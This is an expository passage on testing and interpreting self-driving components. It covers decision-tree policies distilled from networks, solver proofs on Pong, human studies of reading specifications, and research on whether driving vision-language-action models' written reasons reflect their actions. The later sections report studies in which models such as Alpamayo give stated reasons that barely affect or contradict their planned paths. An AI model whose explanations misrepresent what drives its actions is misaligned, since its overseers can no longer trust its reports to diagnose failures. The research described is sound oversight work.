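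For a neural network, the assumption also fails in another way, because the same feature values don't always give the same result. The driving network accelerated towards 11.3 per cent of blue vehicles. If that rate held in each of the table's three tests with a blue vehicle, all three would pass about 70 per cent of the time with one image per test (0.887³ ≈ 0.70). Using nine images per test, only 54 in total, would reduce the chance of missing the fault to about 4 per cent.

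The *SeFaR* results give some idea of whether features need to be tested in pairs. Under the leftmost-lane rule, changing the lighting caused 29.1 per cent of tests to fail, changing a traffic-light pole caused 26.7 per cent, and changing both caused 51.3 per cent. Two independent effects would give 1 − (0.709 × 0.733), or 48 per cent, so testing each feature alone would have revealed nearly all of this. For green trucks, independent effects would give 46 per cent, but the measured figure was 25.5. Those two features evidently interact, but the pair caused fewer failures than green alone.

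Coverage also depends on the list of features. A tester whose glossary had only black, green and blue could cover every combination in it and never draw a teal car. Similarly, TaxiNet's testers did not list the aircraft's shadow, which misled the system. Grouping values into bands can hide differences, since a car at 2 metres and a car at 9 both count as "within 10 metres" unless the tester splits the band. A covering array of scenes leaves out the order of events, which NIST measures separately as sequence coverage.

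## Decision trees copied from trained policies

A covering array helps only if testers have listed the features that affect the component, and they can't read those off a neural network. They can read them off a decision tree, because every input it uses appears in one of its questions. This made-up tree controls a car that is following another vehicle:

- Is the gap under 20 metres?
  - No: keep the current speed.
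  - Yes: is the closing speed over 5 metres per second?
    - Yes: brake hard.
    - No: brake gently.

The tree has two questions and three endpoints, called leaves. A reader can find a fault in it without running a test. A car moving at 20 metres per second will hit a parked truck 21 metres ahead in about a second, but the tree's output in this case is to keep the current speed.

Engineers can write a tree this small by hand. For harder tasks, they usually use reinforcement learning to train a policy, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. Reinforcement learning works much better with networks than with trees. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an existing method for training trees on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart balances a pole. After 200,000 practice runs, the tree scored barely half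 the maximum, so they trained a network first and copied it into a tree.

### How VIPER copies a network

Their method, VIPER, needs a trained network and an estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. Call this estimate the action's score. The method then works as follows:

1. Run the network and record each state it reaches, with the action it chooses there.
2. Give each recorded state a weight equal to score(best action) − score(worst action).
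3. Draw a sample of the recorded states, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard program, which picks questions that separate the states by action.
5. Let the tree control the system for several runs. Record the states it reaches and the action the network would have chosen in each, and add these to the earlier records.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then keep the best tree.

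Step 5 matters because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, and so reaches states the network never visits. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) confirmed on control tasks and simulated robots that copying only from the network's own runs works less well.

The weights direct the tree's questions to the states where a wrong action lowers the score most. Suppose the best action on an empty road scores 100 and the worst 98, while behind a braking truck the best scores 95 and the worst 0. The weights are the differences, 2 and 95, so the sample will contain the truck almost 50 times as often as the empty road.

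Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why counting how often a copy agrees with the network is not enough to judge the copy. A side door near the left end leads to a large prize, and the right end has a slightly smaller one. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A copy that always walks left disagrees with that policy only at the door but wins nothing, while a copy that always walks right disagrees at nearly every step and wins almost as much as the best policy.

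### A failure in Pong, and its repair

Bastani and colleagues first trained a decision tree to copy a network that plays Atari Pong from the screen image. The tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle instead of pixels. It matched the network's perfect score with 769 nodes, including leaves. A tree trained without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do as well.

The researchers could not prove that this tree always wins, because they had no exact model of the Atari game's dynamics. They built a simpler Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, where the player loses only by missing the ball. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played it perfectly in test games. The researchers then used Z3, a general-purpose solver, to try to prove that a ball starting anywhere in the upper half of the screen would always return there within 40 steps. If this holds, the same argument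 applies after each return, so the tree never loses.

Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. This failure could easily go unseen in test games, since even 50 games without a failure only put an upper bound of about 6 per cent on the failure rate, by the 3/*n* bound.

The researchers examined the counterexample and found a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added one question at the top of the tree to select a safer action there. As an alternative fix, they made the paddle slightly longer. After either change, Z3 proved that the player never loses, and each check took less than five seconds.

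That repair is the best practical argument for a readable policy, because it changed the tree's behaviour in one region without changing it elsewhere. By contrast, when researchers retrained TaxiNet's network on extra images of the runway crossing, the whole system got worse. But copying a network into a tree can also add faults. The original Pong network did not fail on this counterexample, although nobody knew whether it would fail on others.

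For cart-pole, a tree with one question and two leaves achieved a perfect score over runs of 200 steps. The proof shows only that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, starting close to upright, in a simplified linear model of the cart. The researchers also looked for a stronger guarantee, that the pole settles back to upright, but neither the tree nor the network it was copied from had this property. They had to copy a conventional controller instead.

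### Why the trees grow

The successes on Pong and cart-pole involve few inputs and simple movements. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks for ten tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, or about 2,000 nodes. The table shows some of their results alongside the earlier ones. Each task is scored on its own scale, and higher scores are better.

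| Task | Source | Size of tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Atari Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Running robot (half-cheetah) | Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Two-legged walking robot | Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
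| Lunar lander | Ringer and Tokic | Up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |

The trees scored 44 per cent lower than the network on the newer running task and 54 per cent lower on the walking task. On the lunar lander the tree did better than its network, perhaps because the network had adapted too closely to its training runs. So using a readable tree doesn't always reduce performance, but the loss can be large when a robot has to coordinate several joints.

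One reason that trees grow is geometric. A sensible rule for the car in the made-up tree is to brake if it would reach the vehicle ahead in less than 3 seconds, which means whenever

gap < 3 × closing speed

On a graph of the two inputs, this boundary is a sloping line. Each question in an ordinary tree compares one input with one number, so the tree can only approximate the line with a staircase. For closing speeds up to 30 metres per second, it needs 18 steps, or about 35 questions, to avoid braking late or more than 5 metres too early. A tree whose questions can combine inputs needs only one question, but Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found such questions harder to understand.

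A tree with thirty-five questions may already be too large to interpret completely. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains a cart-pole tree as four short paths, but says that a 29-node tree for a harder version of the task might be too large to interpret completely. By that standard, the 31-node tree for simplified Pong is borderline and the 769-node one is unreadable as a whole. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism of VIPER, whose trees always give the rule behind a single action but can be too deep for people to work through themselves.

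Ringer and Tokic copied trained policies into decision trees, then tried to shrink the trees. They cut a cart-pole tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. On a version of the lunar lander with continuous controls, the tree scored 90 per cent of the network's average with 1,024 leaves, 62 per cent with 126 and 78 per cent with 32. Scores varied so much between runs that the 32-leaf tree may have beaten the 126-leaf tree by chance.

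Their most successful method removes the branches that the policy uses least, and undoes a cut if the average reward falls too far. This could be dangerous in a car, because the branch for a child running into the road might not be used in any test run, and removing it would then not lower the average reward. Engineers who prune a tree this way need to write test vectors for the rare cases first and rerun them after every cut.

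A copy can also perform well without matching its network closely. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, report a 100-leaf tree that chose the same action as its network in 78.3 per cent of test states. As an explanation of the network, such a tree would be wrong in more than a fifth of those states. But if engineers replace the network with the tree, the explanation is faithful despite these disagreements, because the tree then controls the system.

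### Trees and programs for driving

*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains readable trees directly by reinforcement learning instead of copying them from a trained policy. During training each question has a soft threshold, so that small adjustments have gradual effects. Earlier methods made the thresholds sharp only at the end, which changed the policy's behaviour, whereas this method also uses the sharp version throughout training. Each leaf holds a short formula for steering or acceleration, which avoids many of the steps that a tree with fixed actions needs. The trees matched or outperformed other methods, by up to 33 per cent in driving scenarios, and had 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than the networks.

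In *ADRD*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write the tree. One copy of the model describes driving tactics in words, another turns them into code, and a third reads reports of simulated collisions and suggests corrections. They tested the tree in a simple highway simulator against a reinforcement-learning network and against DiLu, which consults a language model for every decision. The table gives the average number of seconds before a run ended in a dangerous event or reached the time limit.

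| Traffic | Network | DiLu | Written tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 lanes, normal | 10.9 | 23.0 | 25.2 |
| 5 lanes, hard | 8.6 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| 6 lanes, extreme | 5.5 | 10.1 | 13.6 |

The tree also takes less than a millionth of a second per decision, while DiLu takes 12 to 14 seconds, far too slow for driving. The comparison with the network is less impressive because the network trained for only 90,000 steps. None of the three drove safely for long in dense traffic, but some collisions may have been unavoidable because the simulator doesn't allow speeds below 20 metres per second. The language model, o3-mini, is well behind current ones, which might write better trees.

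These trees also grew as the traffic became more difficult. When the model was instructed to drive aggressively, raising only the traffic density from 0.75 to 1.25 on the simulator's scale increased the longest path from 10 questions to 34. For teams of cooperating agents, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes copied trees with about 1,800 questions at a depth of 15 and 4,200 at a depth of 20. A person can't read trees this large in full but can still learn something from them, such as that 18 per cent of the questions concern the distance to the nearest target.

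Programs can be more compact than trees because they allow formulas and named intermediate steps. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) used a language model to write control programs and repeatedly improve the best ones. The programs earned a lower average reward than neural networks, though the paper reports better results on its safety measures. Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 small policies, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, and found that no type gave the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. A small network did best on the lunar lander, and a tree did best on Pong.

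### Rudin's argument and the problem of pixels

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models that are interpretable from the start for high-stakes decisions, because relying on explanations of opaque ones can cause serious harm. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for such a decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

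The results above support her position for decision components with a few meaningful inputs. A manufacturer could not justify using a large network to balance a cart-pole. A large network is easier to justify for a walking robot, since the decision tree lost more than half the score and, with up to 1,024 leaves, was hardly readable anyway.

Perception is much harder, because a reader would learn nothing about the road from a tree's tests on single pixels. Nearly all the readable policies described here start after perception has finished. Bastani and colleagues gave their Pong tree the ball's position, Kohler and colleagues replaced game screens with lists of objects, and Zeng and colleagues assumed that the car already had data on the lanes and the other vehicles' speeds. Even a list of objects can be too long for a small policy. None of Kohler and colleagues' small policies reached the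 target score in Seaquest, a submarine game described by 180 numbers.

Rudin includes computer vision among the fields where interpretable models could replace black boxes, so she does not treat perception as an exception. But nobody in this line of work has produced a perception model that a person can read as easily as a small tree. Her rule requires proof that no such model exists. Failing to find one does not prove this, and it is unclear how anyone could. Applied strictly, the rule would keep neural networks that process camera images off the road.

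One compromise is to use a network for perception and a tree for decisions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests this for cars, with the tree as a safety layer that auditors could check to see why a car braked or swerved. *ConceptTree* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for robot arms. A learned component turns the sensor data into named concepts, and each question in the tree is about one of them. An engineer can change a concept by hand and see whether the decision changes. This shows how the tree uses the concept, but not whether the perception component identified the concept correctly.

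### Whether people can check what they can read

A person can read a rule without being able to judge it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked at 25 papers that claimed people could interpret specifications written in temporal logic, the notation used in Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet. None of the papers had tested the claim on people, so the researchers ran an experiment.

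In one experiment, 62 adults saw a series of capture-the-flag games on a grid, each with a specification for the blue team's movements. Participants decided whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they said whether the specification allowed a losing plan or no plan. Each person judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees.

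Participants got 45 per cent right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored 50 per cent on average. Participants leaned towards "valid", and were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Judging such a specification valid is the most dangerous kind of error for a safety check. The format made no significant difference, although participants preferred English. People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when wrong as when right.

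Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this with a similar game and 55 participants. Before answering, some participants had to draw either three winning routes that met the specification or one losing route. Others did the same with software checking their routes against the specification, and a control group only answered. Overall accuracy was 65 per cent, with no significant difference between the groups. This is not clearly better than the earlier result, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three. The scoring also disadvantaged the group with software feedback, since anyone who gave up on drawing a route got no credit for a correct guess.

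Both tasks are harder than following a tree to a single action. Participants had to reason about every plan a specification allows, which is the kind of problem Z3 solved for Pong. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on a reader to confirm that a component is safe in every situation, but only weak evidence against using a tree to find out what it will do in one situation.

In a study by Paleja and colleagues, 34 people rated trees as easier to simulate and quicker to validate than networks. These ratings don't establish that trees help people check a policy, because participants in a study by Siu and colleagues also had a favourite format, and it did not help them.

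### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied a simpler kind of reading. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up terms such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which all versions gave the same prediction.

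| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting a large mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | People corrected it less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled to the US median | People corrected it less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Corrected less without the warning; no significant difference with it |

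In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but this did not make them better at judging it. The model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and people who could see the formula stayed closer to that price than people who couldn't. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from how unusual the apartment was, and the effect of the warning supports this.

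Later experiments on related tasks also found little benefit. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports slightly smaller errors among people who could see inside the model, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09). *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of AI advice about cars, suggests that details of how a system reached its advice may not help people tell good advice from bad because they add no evidence about the car. Neither study directly repeats the test with the unusual apartment. Participants in all these studies received advice from a model instead of auditing one, so the findings may not carry over to engineers.

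Test vectors avoid part of this problem because the tester decides on the correct output before looking at the component's. Similarly, in the third experiment, the harm from seeing the formula disappeared when people wrote down their own estimates first. Reading the formula also helped the researchers, who saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the apartment that exposed this mistake.

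### Testing a tree branch by branch

The same approach works for the made-up braking tree. Suppose the specification requires the car to brake whenever it would reach the vehicle ahead in less than 3 seconds, and closing speeds never exceed 30 metres per second. The tree gives the same output everywhere in a leaf, and the danger only increases as the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises. A tester can therefore check each leaf at its most dangerous input.

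| Leaf | Most dangerous input | Required | Tree's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 20 metres or more | 20 metres, closing at 30 m/s | Brake | Keep speed: fails |
| Gap under 20 metres, closing at over 5 m/s | Almost touching, closing at 30 m/s | Brake | Brake hard: passes |
| Gap under 20 metres, closing at 5 m/s or less | Almost touching, closing at 5 m/s | Brake | Brake gently: passes |

Three test vectors are enough to check this specification for every possible input, if the programmers coded the thresholds correctly. They don't show whether gentle braking is enough to prevent a collision. That depends on a sequence of decisions, so checking it requires a model of how both vehicles move, as in the Pong proof.

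The tests also assume that the measured gap is correct. If the perception component's estimate can be off by 10 per cent, a vehicle 18.5 metres away may appear to be 20.3 metres away, and the car will keep its speed. Engineers can allow for this by raising the threshold to 22 metres. The car will then brake for every true gap under 20 metres, but it will sometimes also brake for a gap as large as 24.4 metres.

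No threshold helps if the perception component misses the vehicle completely. As with TaxiNet's hand-written controller, a sound decision component can't make up for bad estimates. Testers therefore still need to test with images, and a readable tree can help them choose which ones. If the threshold is 22 metres, mistaking a gap of 60 metres for 50 doesn't affect the braking decision, but mistaking 19 for 23 keeps the car from braking. Most of the test images should therefore show vehicles near the threshold or closer.

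## Driving models that state their reasons

People can read a small decision tree as a whole, but such a tree can't work directly from camera images. Vision-language-action (VLA) models take camera images and output text about the scene along with a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Such a model has billions of weights that nobody can read, but its text can be a plain sentence such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". Researchers have begun to test whether that sentence has anything to do with why the car stops.

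Earlier explanations of camera networks were mostly heat maps. Saliency maps mark the pixels that affect the output most, and attention maps show how heavily the network weights each part of its input. Adebayo and colleagues replaced trained weights with random ones in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) and found that some popular methods still produced nearly the same map. Those maps evidently showed the edges in the picture more than what the network had learned. Jain and Wallace found in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that very different attention weights could often give the same output on language tasks. Reasons written as sentences are easier to understand than heat maps, but they need similar tests of whether they reflect how the network produces its output.

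### How Alpamayo produces a reason and a path

Alpamayo is a family of open VLA models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, whose paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the design. According to *Training Cars to Reason*, the inputs include two seconds of video from each of four cameras and a record of the car's recent movement. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason processes these and continues a sequence in a fixed order:

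camera images → motion history → reason → trajectory

Each item can depend on everything before it, so the trajectory can depend on the reason but also directly on the images and the motion history. The trajectory consists of 64 points at ten per second, and a separate decoder ensures that a real car could follow them.

NVIDIA calls the text a "chain of causation". In practice it is usually one sentence that gives a decision and its cause. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues quote examples:

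- "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side."
- "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps."
- "Resume speed since the toll gate signal turns green."

NVIDIA's researchers chose this form because explanations in earlier driving datasets were often too vague to learn from. Labellers sometimes advised caution without naming an action, or cited irrelevant causes such as sunny weather. They sometimes mentioned events that came after the decision, because they had seen the whole clip.

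Training had four stages:

1. Cosmos-Reason learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about physical scenes.
2. The researchers trained it to predict trajectories as well.
3. They fine-tuned it on driving clips with chain-of-causation labels, which people and AI models had produced together.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded good reasons (as graded by a larger AI model), agreement between reason and path, and good paths.

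On difficult scenes, the resulting model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately than a version that output only trajectories. In closed-loop simulation it left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters. The reinforcement learning stage improved agreement between the model's stated reasons and its actions by 37 per cent on NVIDIA's own measure.

The paper gives three purposes for the text: safety, because the model can consider alternatives and other software can cross-check its reasons during driving; interpretability for people; and a richer training signal. It says the reasoning should "directly condition or control" the path. NVIDIA calls explainability "critical to scaling trust and safety in intelligent vehicles" in its launch announcement. In an article on Alpamayo 2 Super, a newer model with 34 billion weights, NVIDIA recommends using the text to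 find out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action.

Investigators used logged object classes for this kind of diagnosis after the Uber crash in Tempe. Uber's prediction software took the object class as an input, so a wrong class could cause a wrong prediction. Alpamayo's decoder, however, can get its information from the images without using the stated reason. If the stated reason has little effect on the path, engineers who trace a failure to a bad reason may fix the wrong thing.

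### Two kinds of faithfulness

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call a model's reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its action. Reasoning can improve driving without being faithful. They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness.

Mechanistic faithfulness means that the text causes the action. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car's path should turn right. Under the strict definition, the images may influence the path only through the text. No short sentence could meet that standard, because it would leave out details the path depends on, such as the exact curve of the lane. For real models, it is more useful to ask how much the text influences the path.

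Behavioural faithfulness means that text and action agree in the outputs people observe, and checking it requires no intervention. Foutter and colleagues divide the text into a description of the scene, a justification and a short decision such as "yield". They then check five pairs for consistency:

- scene and description
- description and justification
- justification and decision
- decision and path
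- justification and path

An output passes only if all five pairs are consistent. A model could pass every time and still compute its path directly from the images, generating a matching sentence separately. That sentence might help a passenger predict what the car will do, but it could fail to match the path in unusual scenes, the ones engineers most need explained.

Foutter and colleagues argue that every mechanistically faithful model would pass the consistency checks. This is true only if the model also perceives the scene correctly. If a car mistakes a bin for a child, outputs "child ahead" and brakes because of that text, its stated reason is faithful but fails the check between scene and description. The five checks therefore measure a mixture of accuracy and faithfulness.

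### Changing the reason and keeping the images

Testing for mechanistic faithfulness requires an intervention. Manalu and colleagues record the model's reason and path for a scene, replace the reason with an edited one, and compute a new path from the same images and motion history. They then measure the average distance between corresponding points on the two paths.

Any change of wording might move the path slightly, so they also test a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtract its effect:

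effect of the new meaning = (distance moved with the edited reason) − (distance moved with the paraphrase)

If an edited reason moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect of the new meaning is 0.6 metres. To compare models, researchers divide this effect by the distance the path moves when they blank out the cameras.

These are test vectors for an explanation. The input is a scene with a chosen reason, and the expected result follows from what the reason means.

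| Change | Expected result if the explanation is faithful |
|---|---|
| Same reason in different words | Path stays the same |
| "Nudge right" replaces "nudge left" | Path shifts to the right |
| A reason to stop replaces a reason to continue | Path ends in a stop |
| The researchers erase the truck from the images, and the model generates a new reason | Reason no longer mentions the truck, and the car no longer steers around it |

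A car that fails the middle two tests may still be driving well. If the injected reason mentions a pedestrian and the cameras show an empty road, driving on may be safer. A designer might want the images to override a false sentence. But if they do, people cannot rely on the sentence to predict what the car will do.

The last test in the table avoids this conflict because the images and the reason can change together. It is also closest to what people usually want from an explanation. If the truck is the reason for the manoeuvre, the model should no longer make the manoeuvre when the truck is removed.

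### What happened when researchers changed Alpamayo's reasons

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran an intervention test on Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA (2026) released in March 2026. The test used a single scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reason with five others in turn: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. They then repeated the replacements with the camera images, the motion history, or both hidden.

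Alpamayo 1.5's path did not visibly change in any of these settings. The new reasons also had no effect on the paths of OpenREAD, another driving VLA, while it had images. Its paths began to differ when the researchers hid the images, and differed most when they also hid the motion history. Chembu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is "functionally decorative" for action.

Manalu and colleagues tested four models on many more scenes, using a validation set of 349 driving events for the Alpamayo models. They found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasons do affect its path. The table gives the effect of each change as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

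| Change to the reason | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo-R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0% | 7% | 26% | 7% |
| Replaced with meaningless filler | 3% | 1% | 17% | 8% |
| Replaced with a decision from another scene | 14% | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Negated | 18% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Rewritten with a wrong decision | 19% | 15% | 10% | −1% |

The AutoVLA figures come from the same events as the Alpamayo figures, and the ORION figures come from another dataset. Removing the text generally affects AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning does, so they seem to depend much more on having some text in that position than on what it means. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responds consistently to changes in meaning.

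Both studies found that deleting Alpamayo 1.5's stated reason makes almost no difference as long as the model has images and motion history. This makes sense if the reason usually repeats information that the decoder already gets from the images. The studies differ on whether a contradictory reason has any effect.

The larger study is better evidence on this point. Chembu and colleagues judged the effect from plotted paths in one scene, where a shift of half a metre would be easy to miss. Their result is also odd, because the reasons had no effect even when the images and motion history were hidden and the model had little but the text to work from. The injected text may never have reached the decoder, which would explain this. Manalu and colleagues checked their own procedure by feeding each model's original reason back through the same route.

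Even so, the effect is hard to interpret. The wrongly rewritten decisions moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by 0.64 metres on average and its endpoint by 2.1 metres. A 2-metre shift could be full compliance when the decision changes from "nudge left" to "nudge right", but almost no response when it changes from continuing to stopping. A car at 10 metres per second covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds but stops after about 17 if it brakes at 3 m/s², so the endpoint should move by about 47 metres. The published averages mix these cases and do not show whether the path moved in the direction the new reason implied.

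In a related test with 1,000 altered situations, Chembu and colleagues did measure whether a model's path shifted in the right direction. They described a change to the scene in the prompt, such as a light turning red, and compared the new path with a reference path for that situation. Alpamayo 1.5's path shifted meaningfully in the right direction 17 per cent of the time and stayed essentially the same 34 per cent of the time. The best model, WiseAD, shifted correctly 49 per cent of the time. The camera images still showed the original scene, so the test also rewards models for following the text over the images.

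### Do the reason and the path at least agree?

The text could still describe the path correctly even if it has little influence on the path. Manalu and colleagues checked this on unedited outputs in every scene where a model's stated reason committed it to going left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on another. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance.

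The measure behind Alpamayo's very poor result may be unfair to it. Many of the quoted Alpamayo reasons concern small nudges within a lane. On a road that bends right, a car can nudge left around a truck and still end up several metres to the right after six seconds. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended 7 metres apart, which suggests larger manoeuvres that are easier to classify. Measuring each path from the centre of the lane would be fairer.

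Another test also found poor agreement between stated reasons and planned paths. Foutter and colleagues used an image model to add hazards, such as a falling cyclist or a fire, to 66 real driving scenes. An AI judge then assessed whether each driving model's text and path responded to the hazard. Alpamayo 1.5 gave an appropriate reason in 11 scenes and planned an appropriate path in 10, but its reason and path were correctly linked in only three (counts calculated from the published percentages). In one example, a model wrote that the car would yield to the cyclist but planned a path that steered without slowing down. The models had never trained on generated images, so they might do better with real hazards.

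Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to erase real objects that the models had named as reasons, including 157 for Alpamayo 1.5, and had the models generate new reasons and paths. The new reasons never treated the erased object as still present, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. However, the new paths did not always match the new reasons. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, while its path stayed nearly the same. The researchers do not report how often such mismatches occurred, so the test that comes closest to checking whether a named object caused the manoeuvre has no clear numerical result yet.

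### Training the action to follow the text

Better training might make the reasons faithful, and the Alpamayo models offer some evidence for this. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training, while Alpamayo 1.5 also had reinforcement learning and responded much more consistently to changes in meaning. NVIDIA's reward for agreement between reason and path may be responsible. But NVIDIA also added features such as navigation guidance to the newer model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

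Foutter and colleagues trained a small vision-language model, Pinocchio, to judge each pair on their five consistency checks, then used its judgments as a reward to train a driving model. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 61 per cent of the driving model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43 per cent for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. The model trained on Pinocchio's judgments had an average path error about 4 per cent larger.

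The reported improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Google's Gemini model both produced Pinocchio's training labels and graded the final outputs. The researchers report that Pinocchio did 1.6 times as well as Alpamayo 1.5 on the added hazards, but this means only five scenes against three. They also acknowledge that consistent outputs do not prove that the text causes the action.

*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Foundation Model Team at the Chinese carmaker XPeng, replaces sentences with two to six tokens from a fixed list. A right turn near a pedestrian might become RIGHT_TURN_PREPARE, DECELERATE, HAZARD_YIELD. To label the training data, a program works out what the car did in a recorded drive. Several vision-language models generate possible reasons, and the program converts the most widely supported one into tokens.

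During training, the path decoder receives the correct tokens, which contain information about what the driver did next. The images alone often can't supply this information, for example when a driver could either stay in the lane or overtake. Training should therefore favour a decoder that uses the tokens.

The XPeng team compared four versions of the model on recorded drives. The errors below are distances from the human driver's path, and the times are worst cases for generating the reasoning on a data-centre processor.

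| Reasoning given to the path decoder | Average forward error over 6 seconds, general driving | Sideways error after 6 seconds, lane changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 m | 1.62 m | None |
| Sentences | 1.44 m | 0.77 m | 279–307 ms |
| Short tokens without paired reasons and actions | 1.37 m | 0.71 m | Not reported |
| XCoT tokens | 1.32 m | 0.65 m | 39–66 ms |

The tokens are clearly faster than sentences. A car that plans 12 times a second has 83 milliseconds for each plan, and generating sentences takes more than three times that long. The gain in accuracy is smaller, since sentences already removed about half of the sideways error in lane changes. In a separate lane-change experiment, XCoT tokens alone reduced that error by 25 per cent, much less than the 60 per cent in the table.

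These results don't show that the tokens control the path. The decoder can still get information directly from the images, as it can in Alpamayo, and the XPeng team reports no test that swaps the tokens. Tokens would be easier to test this way than sentences, because each token has a defined meaning. If a tester replaces LANE_KEEPING with NAV_LEFT_LANE_CHANGE when the lane to the left is free, the path should move one lane to the left, and a simple program can check whether it does.

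Tokens are less useful as explanations. HAZARD_YIELD does not identify the hazard, so an investigator would still need a separate record of what the car detected.

### Reasons that are useful only in training

Another reply is that the text can be useful even if it never influences the car's path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 171 papers on reasoning in autonomous driving, suggests that written reasoning may be most useful as "a training-time scaffold", where a model learns from written reasons and later drives with shorter text or none. This would explain how reasons can improve Alpamayo's planning even though deleting them during driving changes almost nothing.

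The evidence for this benefit is mixed. Manalu and colleagues describe a study by Song and colleagues, who trained driving models with and without written reasoning and found that models could still plan well without it. Foutter and colleagues had an annotator compare, for 200 scenes, the reasons Alpamayo models gave before and after reinforcement learning. After the training, the model often planned better paths even where its reasons had stayed the same or become worse.

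Training a model for driving can also damage its reasoning. Chembu and colleagues tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. Cosmos-Reason-2, the general model from which NVIDIA built Alpamayo 1.5, answered 70.6 per cent correctly. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9 per cent, below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing, though the researchers counted answers in the wrong format as errors.

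The researchers suspect NVIDIA's reward for agreement between reason and path, which may favour stock explanations of ordinary driving. OpenREAD, whose training rewarded correct answers separately from good paths, scored only 2.3 points below its own general model. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared only three reward designs and retrained none of the models.

NVIDIA also recommends Alpamayo 2 Super for labelling other models' training data. By default, the model receives the path the car took before it writes the reason. This is reasonable for labelling, because people can check the label against the recording. But the reason is an explanation after the fact, so it can't show why the original driver or software chose that path.

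### Predicting failures from the internal state

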